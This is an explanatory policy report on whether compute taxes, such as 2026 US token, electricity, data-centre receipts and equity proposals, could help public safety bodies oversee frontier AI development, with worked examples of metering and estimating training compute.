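# Compute taxes as a route to AI oversight

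## What a compute tax is and why it might help oversight

A compute tax is a tax whose amount depends on the computing used for artificial intelligence. It can fall on the electricity a data centre uses, the chips inside it, the hours customers rent those chips, the number of calculations the chips perform, or the text a finished model reads and writes. Members of the US Congress proposed several such taxes in 2026, mainly to raise money for workers and communities that AI might harm. To collect one, a government would have to measure taxpayers' computing and check the measurements. Public agencies that worry about dangerous AI want much of the same information, so a tax might help with oversight as well as raise revenue.

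### The computing and the tax

"Compute" means the computing work that trains or runs an AI model and, loosely, the chips that do it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating AI through compute. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can copy. Building a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one large building that uses a lot of power, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Anyone who can count chips, or hours of chip use, therefore has some idea of who could build such a model.

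Training builds a model. Chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference is running the model afterwards, as when a chatbot answers a customer. A developer may also run inference internally, for example by using its own model to write code or run experiments, and this use produces no sale or invoice. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. Companies usually sell inference by the token, a unit of text or other data that is often a word or part of one.

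Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers. The training runs that produce released models use a small part of the R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. A tax on training released models would therefore cover only a small part of these companies' compute.

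A compute tax can fall on the stock of compute, meaning the chips and data centres themselves, or on its flow, meaning their use. Albrecht takes this distinction from the economists Korinek and Lockwood in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. The token tax is a flow tax. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which urges researchers to study the idea, defines it as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale and gives 10% as an example rate.

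The tax base is what the tax applies to, which in that example is the price of the tokens a company sells. The rate is the amount due on each unit of the base, here ten cents on the dollar. The collection point is the firm that must file and pay. Here that would be the AI company rather than its customers, much as a shop hands over the sales tax its customers bear. The return is the form the firm files. A company that sold $50 million of taxable tokens in a quarter would report that figure and the $5 million it owes. An audit is the tax authority's check on the return. An inspector might compare the $50 million with customers' invoices, or with the usage logs of the cloud company whose chips generated the tokens.

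The choice of tax base also affects what overseers can learn from a tax return. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that halves the number of operations its model needs to write the same 1,000 tokens of code. A tax on operations then falls by half, while a tax on tokens does not change. They count this in favour of tokens, because they want the tax to follow the economic value of the work. For oversight, both bases have a drawback. A token return would not show that half of the developer's chips are now free for other work, while an operations return would show a fall even though the model is doing as much as before.

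### Six questions for a safety body

A safety body is a public agency that assesses dangerous AI, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office. The danger in question is a model that could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or that its developer could not control. To find such a model in time, the agency would want to know six things:

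1. Who is computing?
2. Where?
3. How much?
4. For what purpose?
5. Which model results?
6. How dangerous is that model?

A meter, a tax return or an audit helps oversight to the extent that it helps to answer one of these questions, which are all harder to answer than they look.

A register of chip owners would not be enough to show who is using AI compute, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A list of famous laboratories would also be incomplete. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably account for less than half of the world's supply.

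It can also be unclear where to tax compute, because customers reach rented chips over the internet. The machines, their users and the company's legal home may be in three different countries. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2025) argues that AI is so hard to locate that each country should tax it based on where its users are. Irwin and colleagues favour the same principle for tokens. This is a sensible way to stop companies from moving their servers to a tax haven, but it shows the government only where the customers are, not where the machines are.

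Outsiders can only estimate an AI developer's compute within a wide range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, a common unit based on an Nvidia chip. It is even harder for outsiders to tell what the compute is used for. A long training run draws a lot of power at a steady rate, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can look the same on an electricity meter.

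Even an exact total of the compute a laboratory used for AI would not show which models it trained. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once, or use them all for one much larger run. Even if the model were known, someone would have to test it to find out how dangerous it is. Sastry and colleagues regard training compute as a good rough proxy for the risk of the most advanced general-purpose systems, but a poor one for some narrow systems, which can be dangerous with little compute.

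A compute tax would probably be most useful for showing who is using compute, where, and how much, because tax returns ordinarily record names, addresses and quantities. It might also reveal something about purpose, which tax law sometimes considers, as when an inspector asks whether a car is for business or private use. It would probably not show how dangerous an AI system is, since no familiar tax form covers what a piece of software could help a terrorist do.

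### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim for a compute tax is that it would create oversight that would not otherwise exist. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that a tax on AI chips "would also create a tracking regime", presumably because an authority cannot tax a chip without knowing who holds it. But most of the essay is about difficulties. A company's use of its own models is hard to detect, tax enforcement is far slower than the threats that worry him, and robustly collecting a tax on every use of a model would take a "draconian monitoring regime" across the world. He preferred a tax on training runs, which are easier to track. His objection comes close to reversing the strong claim, because it implies that monitoring would have to be in place before the tax could work.

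Still, filings made for one purpose are sometimes useful for another. Denain and Wu could calculate their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to tell investors what they spent. The documents showed $141 million of research compute at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai, numbers that AI companies rarely disclose. But the example overstates the case for a compute tax, because tax returns, unlike prospectuses, are not public, and because the researchers also needed the companies' published models to work out where the money had gone.

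The weak form of the argument is that a compute tax makes oversight authorised by a separate law cheaper or politically easier. Suppose a safety law already obliges developers to report large training runs. A tax on chip-hours would give the agency a second figure to check each report against, from records that companies must keep anyway. The tax would also make such reporting seem less unusual. Sastry and colleagues make a similar argument for a registry of AI chips, noting that American businesses must already tell the tax authority about any cash receipt above $10,000.

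A compute tax could also help by funding oversight. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that Congress set aside no more than $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026. They propose that a levy on the AI industry pay for its supervision, as fees on tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. This is a real benefit but a weak reason to tax compute in particular, because a levy on profits would pay for the same inspectors without requiring anyone to count chips.

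The two forms depend on different evidence. The strong form is hard to defend wherever a government could get the same facts by simply requiring companies to report them. The US government did this without a tax in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to disclose the location and total computing power of their large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A defender of the strong form can fairly reply that a tax written into statute would have been harder to undo, but that argument is about political durability, which brings it close to the weak form.

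### Why go through the tax system

A compute tax could use the existing tax system. Companies know how to file and pay, accountants can help them, and the law already punishes late and false returns. Faivre and Cen add that tax authorities could check new filings against records they hold on many AI companies, whereas a new safety regime has to develop its audit methods and hire its experts from scratch. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need sixty votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

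Some of the records needed for a tax on tokens already exist. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the large vendors report a token count with every response and bill by it, and the count can include the "reasoning" tokens a model generates while working towards an answer. Vendors could prepare a quarterly token tax return almost directly from their billing systems.

The features that make a tax easy to collect can also make it uninformative. Faivre and Cen count it as an advantage that a tax can attach to a measurable quantity without a definition of "AI". But a tax return that records only kilowatt-hours leaves out the AI activity that a safety body is looking for. The token tax has a similar weakness. Faivre and Cen point out that it misses training and development before a model goes on sale, and Irwin and colleagues concede that a company running an open model on its own hardware could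 escape it. Sold tokens are the easiest to count, but they come from models that outsiders can already try. The tax misses models that nobody outside the developer has seen, because they generate no sales.

### What the current proposals are for

Avi-Yonah writes that taxes can raise revenue, redistribute it and regulate behaviour. His own plan is regulatory. It would tax AI programs according to an index of harms such as defamation and copyright infringement, and he notes that an ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue because the taxed behaviour stops. *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax the training of any sufficiently large model to slow progress towards human-level AI. Both proposals are meant to change what developers do, and neither is mainly intended to help a government monitor them.

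Most current proposals have even less to do with safety. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, say that many who want to tax AI aim to raise money for displaced workers. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* surveys proposals from summer 2026, which would spend the revenue on public employment, housing, infrastructure or direct payments to citizens. When the Office of Rep. Greg Casar announced a token tax bill in August 2026, it presented the tax as a way to fund jobs and discourage layoffs, and did not mention oversight of dangerous models. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) traces governments' interest to the fear of losing the taxes that workers now pay. Irwin and colleagues, who come from AI safety research, say explicitly that their token tax addresses economic risks.

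The oversight benefit is therefore mostly an inference. It is based on what tax authorities generally have to find out to collect a tax, and hardly at all on what the drafters of these taxes wanted to learn. Whether the inference holds depends on details that most proposals leave open, especially what the meter records and who may see the tax return.

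## What governments already know, and what the 2026 tax proposals would add

A tax return is useful to a safety body only if it contains information the government does not already have. Several laws already require the developers of the largest models to report to public agencies, and in late 2026 two American companies began letting outside assessors work inside their organizations. These arrangements cover the danger of released models fairly well, but they cover the location and total amount of compute poorly, so a tax would add the most information there.

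### Reporting duties that exist without a tax

The European Union ties developers' duties most directly to compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, roughly a month's work for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, keep records of the operations, time and energy used in training, and provide those records to the EU AI Office on request. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them.

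The Commission therefore learns who trained a large model, how many operations it took, and how dangerous the developer thinks it is, but does not routinely learn where the chips are or how much compute the company used for everything else. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble exempts a model that a developer uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU.

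California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers more of developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send the office a summary of any catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. That last duty can cover models that are never sold. But the law does not require a count of operations or a list of data centres, so the state can infer only that a developer subject to the law has crossed the threshold.

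Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

The US government has tried to collect information about compute more directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. That September it proposed quarterly reports from companies planning training runs above 10^26 operations and from owners of very large clusters. The AI reporting requirements in both proposals relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked before either proposal became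 a final rule. The customer-identification proposal also relied on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers renting American servers, and the revocation left that order in place. Without a rule of this kind, the government has no routine way to learn who is renting thousands of chips.

Congress could restore some reporting without taxing anyone. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), Representative Beyer's H.R. 8094 would require companies to give the Federal Trade Commission details of each foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build products). These details include the model's size, its test results and the computing power behind it. The bill is a useful comparison for every tax below because it would require companies to report some of the same facts directly.

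The outside assessors see more than any of these agencies, but they work for private organisations and by invitation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Assessors with this sort of access could in principle answer all six of a safety body's questions, but only about a company that has invited them, and Anthropic or OpenAI could end its arrangement.

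### The proposals on the table

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts 34 proposals by who would pay, from data centre operators to employers who replace workers. Ten fall on data centres and only two on chips.

Many of these ideas are still too vague to show what a taxpayer would file. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) calls Senator Elizabeth Warren a leading proponent of taxing the industry. She wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres consume. The investor Mark Cuban has called for a token tax, as did Tom Steyer when he ran for governor of California. Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that large AI companies process, but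 Bloomberg Government found no figure for the fraction. A bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September 2026 would tax the AI and digital advertising of the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026).

Five measures are specific enough to compare. Virginia's is the only one in force. If the current Congress doesn't pass the three federal bills before it ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

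| Measure | Base and rate | Who pays, and who is exempt | Status | What its returns would newly show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar, H.R. 10044) | The larger of 2% of the value of tokens and 3% of AI transactions; both rates rise with unemployment | Large developers and sellers of foundation models, and some users of open-weight models; some research and nonprofit uses are exempt | Introduced August 6, 2026; referred to two House committees | Who sells AI and how much; perhaps training and internal use |
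| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas, H.R. 10102) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity | Data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity | Introduced August 2026 | Where data centres are, and how much power they use |
| Virginia's data centre electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Every data centre operator in the state | In force from July 1, 2026 until July 1, 2028 | The same for one state, including power that sites generate themselves |
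| Data Center Public Investment excise tax (Wyden) | A low single-digit percentage of actual or deemed receipts | Data centre operators; small corporate IT departments and small local operators are exempt | Staff white paper, August 2026 | Who operates large sites, what they cost to run, and who their main customers are |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders, S. 4825) | New shares equal to half the company | AI businesses with receipts above $200 million | Introduced June 18, 2026; in committee | Which companies qualify, and sometimes whether a model passed 10^25 operations |

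The five proposals would tax sales, electricity, costs or shares rather than chip-hours or operations. A safety body would have to infer compute use from the tax data.

### Casar's token tax

Under Representative Greg Casar's bill, a company would pay the larger of two amounts, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed in the year. The second is 3% of the combined total of what it received for AI services and certain dealings with related companies. These rates apply while U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5%.

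Casar explained the design in a *New York Times* interview that TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reprints. Tokens and revenue are two measures of how much AI a company sells, and taxing the larger stops companies from "gaming the system" by redefining a token. (Economists have other objections to taxing tokens, which concern efficiency rather than oversight.)

At the starting rates, though, the token measure would rarely determine the tax owed. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services, all of them tokens at market prices. It would owe $200 million based on tokens and $300 million based on transactions, so it would pay $300 million. The token figure matters only once the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the transactions, here $15 billion. That could happen if the company provided a lot of free use, or if the tokens it processed for itself counted.

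A company would still have to calculate both figures to know which was larger, so the tax authority could ask for both on the return. But when the token figure is far too low to affect the tax bill, neither the company nor the auditor has money at stake in getting it right, so a safety body should trust it less than the revenue figure.

The bill's value for oversight depends heavily on whether "processed" includes training and internal use, and the public descriptions conflict on this. The official title in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) refers to a tax on "token usage", which sounds broad. PolicyRisk describes the tax as applying to companies that develop models as well as those that sell access to them, and the use of market value rather than price suggests that some taxed tokens might have no price. In the sponsors' press release, Representative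 Valerie Foushee describes taxing "tokens used by large AI companies". On this broad reading, a developer owes tax on the tokens its model processes when writing the company's own code.

Statements from the main sponsor, Rep. Greg Casar, better support the narrower reading. His office's summary describes the tax base as the tokens that companies "sell", and in the interview he presented both measures as measures of sales. The exemption for some research could also exclude much of the activity before a model's release. But the sponsors' explanations do not settle the question, which depends on how the statute defines "processed" and on the rules that the Treasury would write under it. The bill therefore cannot yet be relied on to reveal training runs or internal use.

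If training tokens did count, taxing them would raise little money but give the government a lot of information. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Training tokens have no market price, but at an assumed $1 per million, the whole run would be worth $15 million and the tax would be $300,000, a negligible amount for a large developer. But the developer would have to report the training run on its tax return, possibly for a model that nobody outside the company knew about.

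The bill treats open-weight models differently, because anyone can download and run their files and there may be no seller to tax. Casar's office says the company deploying such a model would pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This is the only one of the five measures that depends on what AI is used for. Enforcing it would mean finding companies that run AI on their own machines, which overseers also find hard. But the test covers only cutting staff, so a company planning a cyberattack with an open-weight model would owe nothing under it. Companies would also have an obvious reason to say they had bought the system for some other purpose.

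### Taxes on data centre electricity

Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would instead tax electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, with a threshold of 1 megawatt. A site that drew exactly 1 megawatt all year would use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, which comes to $87,600 at that rate. One megawatt can run roughly 700 H100s with their cooling and networking, far fewer than a leading training run needs. Almost any site that matters to a safety body would therefore have to file, and so would a great many others.

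Leddy reports that Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average load of about 20 gigawatts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the same total for all American data centres in 2023, before much of the current building boom, so the true figure is probably higher now. A tax could help because officials could add up the electricity use reported for each site, instead of relying on researchers' estimates of the national total.

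Virginia is already collecting a tax of this kind. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) applies to all the electricity each data centre consumes in a month. Its definition of a data centre does not mention AI and is based on the site's main service, the centralised storage, management and processing of digital data. According to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the tax on June 30, the day before it took effect, and the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. The Uptime Institute (2026) calculates that this cap corresponds to an average load of about 6.23 gigawatts. A site running at 90% of its 100-megawatt maximum load would owe about $8.7 million a year before any refund.

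The returns go to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, rather than to the state's tax department. Operators report purchased power monthly and self-generated power quarterly, with the first returns due in September 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*. Utilities must also list the tax separately on each data centre's bill, the National Law Review notes.

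The tax would add little new information about bought power, because the utility already meters the site and bills it every month. It would gather those readings in one place and label them as data centre use, which would be convenient for an overseer. It would add more for self-generated power, because a company that builds its own gas turbines may have no utility bill for an outsider to consult, and it would now have to file a return. This could become the most useful part of the tax if more developers build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

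Virginia may have learned more about computing equipment from its sales tax exemption for data centres than it will from the tax. According to a state report cited by the Uptime Institute, operators saved about $1.94 billion in sales tax on $33.2 billion of exempt equipment in fiscal year 2025. To calculate that saving, the state needed figures on what companies had bought. Equipment spending is a better proxy for the number of chips than electricity use is, although it also includes storage, cooling and ordinary servers.

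Neither electricity tax identifies who is computing. The data centre pays both, and an operator that rents space to twenty companies can file a single total for all of them. A safety body could learn that a site in northern Virginia had doubled its consumption since spring, but it would then have to ask the operator which tenant was responsible and the tenant what it was doing.

### Wyden's tax on data centre receipts

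Senator Ron Wyden's plan would tax a party closer to the tenant. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would tax the gross receipts of data centre operators, the companies that run the sites and can sell their services, whether or not they own the buildings. The staff took comments on the white paper until August 31 and planned to publish draft legislation in the fall.

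A company that owns a data centre and uses it only for its own AI has no receipts from it to tax. The staff would therefore calculate a deemed minimum from the site's costs. They would add a portion of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on its actual receipts or this minimum, whichever was greater.

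Suppose a developer runs a data centre for its own use, and $800 million of its equipment and building costs count each year. Electricity adds $120 million, and rent and wages add another $80 million, for a total of $1 billion. With a 20% margin, the deemed receipts are $1.2 billion. At a 2% rate, the developer owes $24 million, even though it sold nothing. The white paper does not set the portion of equipment and building costs that counts, the margin or the exact rate, so these numbers only illustrate the method.

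Of the five measures, this one is most clearly designed to cover internal use. The costs are much the same whether the chips are used for serving customers, training a new model or running experiments, so the tax would apply to all three, and the tax return would not show which of them the chips were used for.

The rule about who must use the deemed minimum could be even more useful to an overseer. It would cover the largest operators, for example those with more than $25 billion of data centre assets. It would also cover any data centre that provides more than half its services to one "major data center payor", possibly defined as a company that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Applying this test requires knowing which company uses most of each site. An AI developer that owns no chips but rents several whole data centres would appear in the tax records of all of them.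 The staff also want to cover companies that finance or guarantee a site without owning it, which would make the contracts behind new data centres subject to audit.

That would identify who is computing, a safety body's first question, better than an electricity tax could. It would mainly miss smaller customers and foreign sites. A developer that spread its work over many data centres and never took more than half of any one might not trigger the test. The staff have decided to tax data centres in space, but they say that those abroad that serve American customers need "further consideration".

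The white paper also proposes ending some tax breaks for new data centres, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, introduced in July, would end that deduction for businesses that control AI data centres. Either change would give companies a reason to record the cost and date of data centre equipment separately from their other assets in their tax accounts. An auditor could use the resulting records to estimate how fast a company was adding chips, although neither change would create a new tax or return.

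### Sanders's tax in shares, and the seats that come with it

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* bases the amount a company owes on its shares and uses compute only to help decide which companies owe it, so it is not strictly a compute tax. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. If the company later issued more shares, it would owe the government a matching number. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists the bill as in committee since its introduction.

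As written, the tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million of annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". This is much broader than Osmonbekov's description of it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A mixed business such as Google's parent would have to split off its AI operations within 90 days. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. Each year the Treasury and the Commerce Department would adjust the threshold to keep it equivalent as training methods improve.

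Putting this definition into the tax code would give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a reason to examine training runs. If a company claimed that its model fell below the threshold, an inspector would need its training records to check. The yearly adjustment would also require officials to track how much more a given number of operations can achieve, which is close to the work of a safety body. But the definition would probably make a difference for few companies, because a large AI company that operates data centres qualifies regardless of what it has trained. The threshold would matter mainly for developers that rent all their computing, and even some of those might qualify because the bill covers any business with activities "related to" AI data centres. A well-funded laboratory that has sold nothing would escape the tax because it has no receipts.

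The return would mostly cover shares, including how many the company had outstanding in each class and how many it had issued to the government. The penalty for not filing would be $1 million, which is trivial for these companies, but a company that underpays would have to hand over 60% of its equity instead of 50%. Business customers would also have to report large purchases from AI companies. None of these forms would collect information on how many chips a company uses, where they are, or what it is training.

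The government would learn far more from the shares than from the return. A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares and place as many representatives on each company's board as the shares allowed. Directors can normally see a company's internal documents and question its managers. A representative could ask which models were in training, in which data centres and on how many chips, and what safety tests had found, including for unreleased models. The bill lists public safety among the goals these directors must advance, and protects them from legal challenge when they put it ahead of profit.

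The bill does not, however, require the commission to pass anything to CAISI or another safety body. The commission's public reports would leave out confidential information that could affect the share price, which presumably includes most news about an unreleased model. Only one commissioner needs experience with AI, and another represents public safety or national security. The government's directors would have a firmer right of access than the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but probably less technical skill. They might know that a model had failed a test but be unable to judge whether the test was the right one.

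The government's access would come from owning half the company, even though the bill calls the transfer of shares a tax. The government would get the same board seats if it bought the shares, and Congress could create a public observer on each board by statute without taking any equity. Counting the board seats as a benefit of taxing AI would therefore greatly overstate how good tax administration is at oversight.

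## What can be metered: electricity, chips, chip-hours, operations and tokens

The drafters of the 2026 measures had some practical reasons to avoid chip-hours and operations, the two units closest to what a safety body wants to count. Utilities have metered electricity for more than a century, while no government has an independent meter for operations. Officials can convert one unit into another only by making assumptions about the chips and how heavily they are used.

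### One training run in five units

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. Assume that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in a number format common in training. Assume also that the chips average 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. This share is the utilisation. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run takes:

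100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on its third day and California's 10^26 on its twenty-ninth.

Two more assumptions are enough to calculate a tax on it: each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, and costs $2 an hour to use. The site would draw 140 megawatts and use 336 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, and the chip time would be worth $480 million.

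| Unit | Amount in the run | Assumed tax | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 336 million kilowatt-hours | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $3.4 million |
| Chips | 100,000 | $480 per chip | $48 million |
| Chip-hours | 240 million | 10% of a $2 price | $48 million |
| Operations | 3.5 × 10^26 | 14 cents per 10^18 operations | $48 million |
| Tokens sold | None | 10% of sales | Nothing |

The rates for chips and operations are arbitrary, set to raise the same amount as the chip-hour tax. The electricity tax uses the rate in Representative Salinas's bill and adds only 0.7% to the cost of the chip time. The token tax raises nothing because the developer has not sold anything yet.

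### Electricity and chips

A commercial electricity meter is typically accurate to within about half a percent. Checking a data centre's tax return against its utility bills would cost very little, although a site that generates its own power would need a separate meter and occasional inspections. The readings show where computing might be happening and give a rough upper limit on how much.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection, and notes that infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat. But no published study has measured how often such monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Power monitoring also works much better for large runs than for small ones. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts, while the example run draws more than 900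 times as much.

An electricity meter may be accurate to half a percent, but its reading is a much less accurate measure of AI compute. Suppose an official knows only that a site used 336 GWh. If its chips are a newer type that performs twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the site could have done 7 × 10^26 operations. If they are the chips in the example but half the power went to ordinary web hosting, the figure is 1.7 × 10^26, about a quarter of that.

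Counting chips avoids some of this guesswork. Manufacturers know how many they have shipped and to whom, and owners list them in their accounts. An inspector can check those records against the serial numbers at a site, which is slow but requires no access to the developer's software. The count shows who owns the chips and where they are. Irwin and colleagues suggest using a register of advanced chips to find companies that a tax on sold tokens would miss because they run AI models on their own machines.

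A chip count also sets an upper limit on how much computing the owner could do. At the assumed speed and utilisation, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for nearly four runs like the example. The count doesn't show whether they did, because it includes idle chips. The register would also have to list each chip's type, since newer chips are several times faster than older ones.

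### Chip-hours

A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. Compute providers already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and customers have good reason to dispute mistakes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists other details that providers collect, including the type of chip, how the chips are networked and how much power they draw. A safety body can use these existing records to learn who is computing, where and how much, which answers three of its six questions.

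The records have two main gaps. Each provider records only its own customers' use, so if a developer rents from several providers, someone would have to add up its accounts. And a developer that owns its chips receives no bill. Its scheduling software probably logs which jobs ran on which chips, but the developer controls those logs.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes using compute providers as intermediaries for regulators, distinguishes compute accounting, which measures the size of a customer's workload, from workload classification, which identifies its type. Only classification can distinguish one large training run from several small ones or from serving a model to users. The paper also points out that few customers of any provider have enough chips to train a leading model, so an agency could limit its questions to those customers.

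Software can do some of the classification. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and they become less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers. Even 95% accuracy would leave a lot of checking to do. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

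Under a 10% tax on the price of chip time, a company would report dollars, and an official would have to guess the hourly price to work out the number of chip-hours. The example's $480 million is 240 million chip-hours at $2 each but 160 million at $3. Requiring companies to report chip-hours as well as dollars would remove the need to guess, with almost no extra work. A company that uses its own chips pays no price, so the law would have to assign one, much as Senator Wyden's staff would do with data centre receipts.

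### Estimating operations

Current laws on large models set their thresholds in operations, but developers report the figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent technical way to verify them. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

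The design-based estimate for the type of model behind today's chatbots is usually:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model makes its prediction with about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta reported that it trained its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

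The formula leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. Counting the wrong parameters can cause a bigger error, because many models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The correct figure for its 14.8 trillion training tokens is therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is well below the EU's threshold, but counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which is well above it. The factor of 6 is also wrong for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. The model generates a lot of text at that stage, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer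 may train on only part of that text.

The hardware-based estimate is the one behind the worked example:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The number of chips and the time are easy to document, so most of the error comes from the other two terms. Nvidia's chips have several peak speeds. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the advertised figure doubles again for calculations in which a set share of the numbers are zero. Using the wrong speed can make the estimate two or four times too high.

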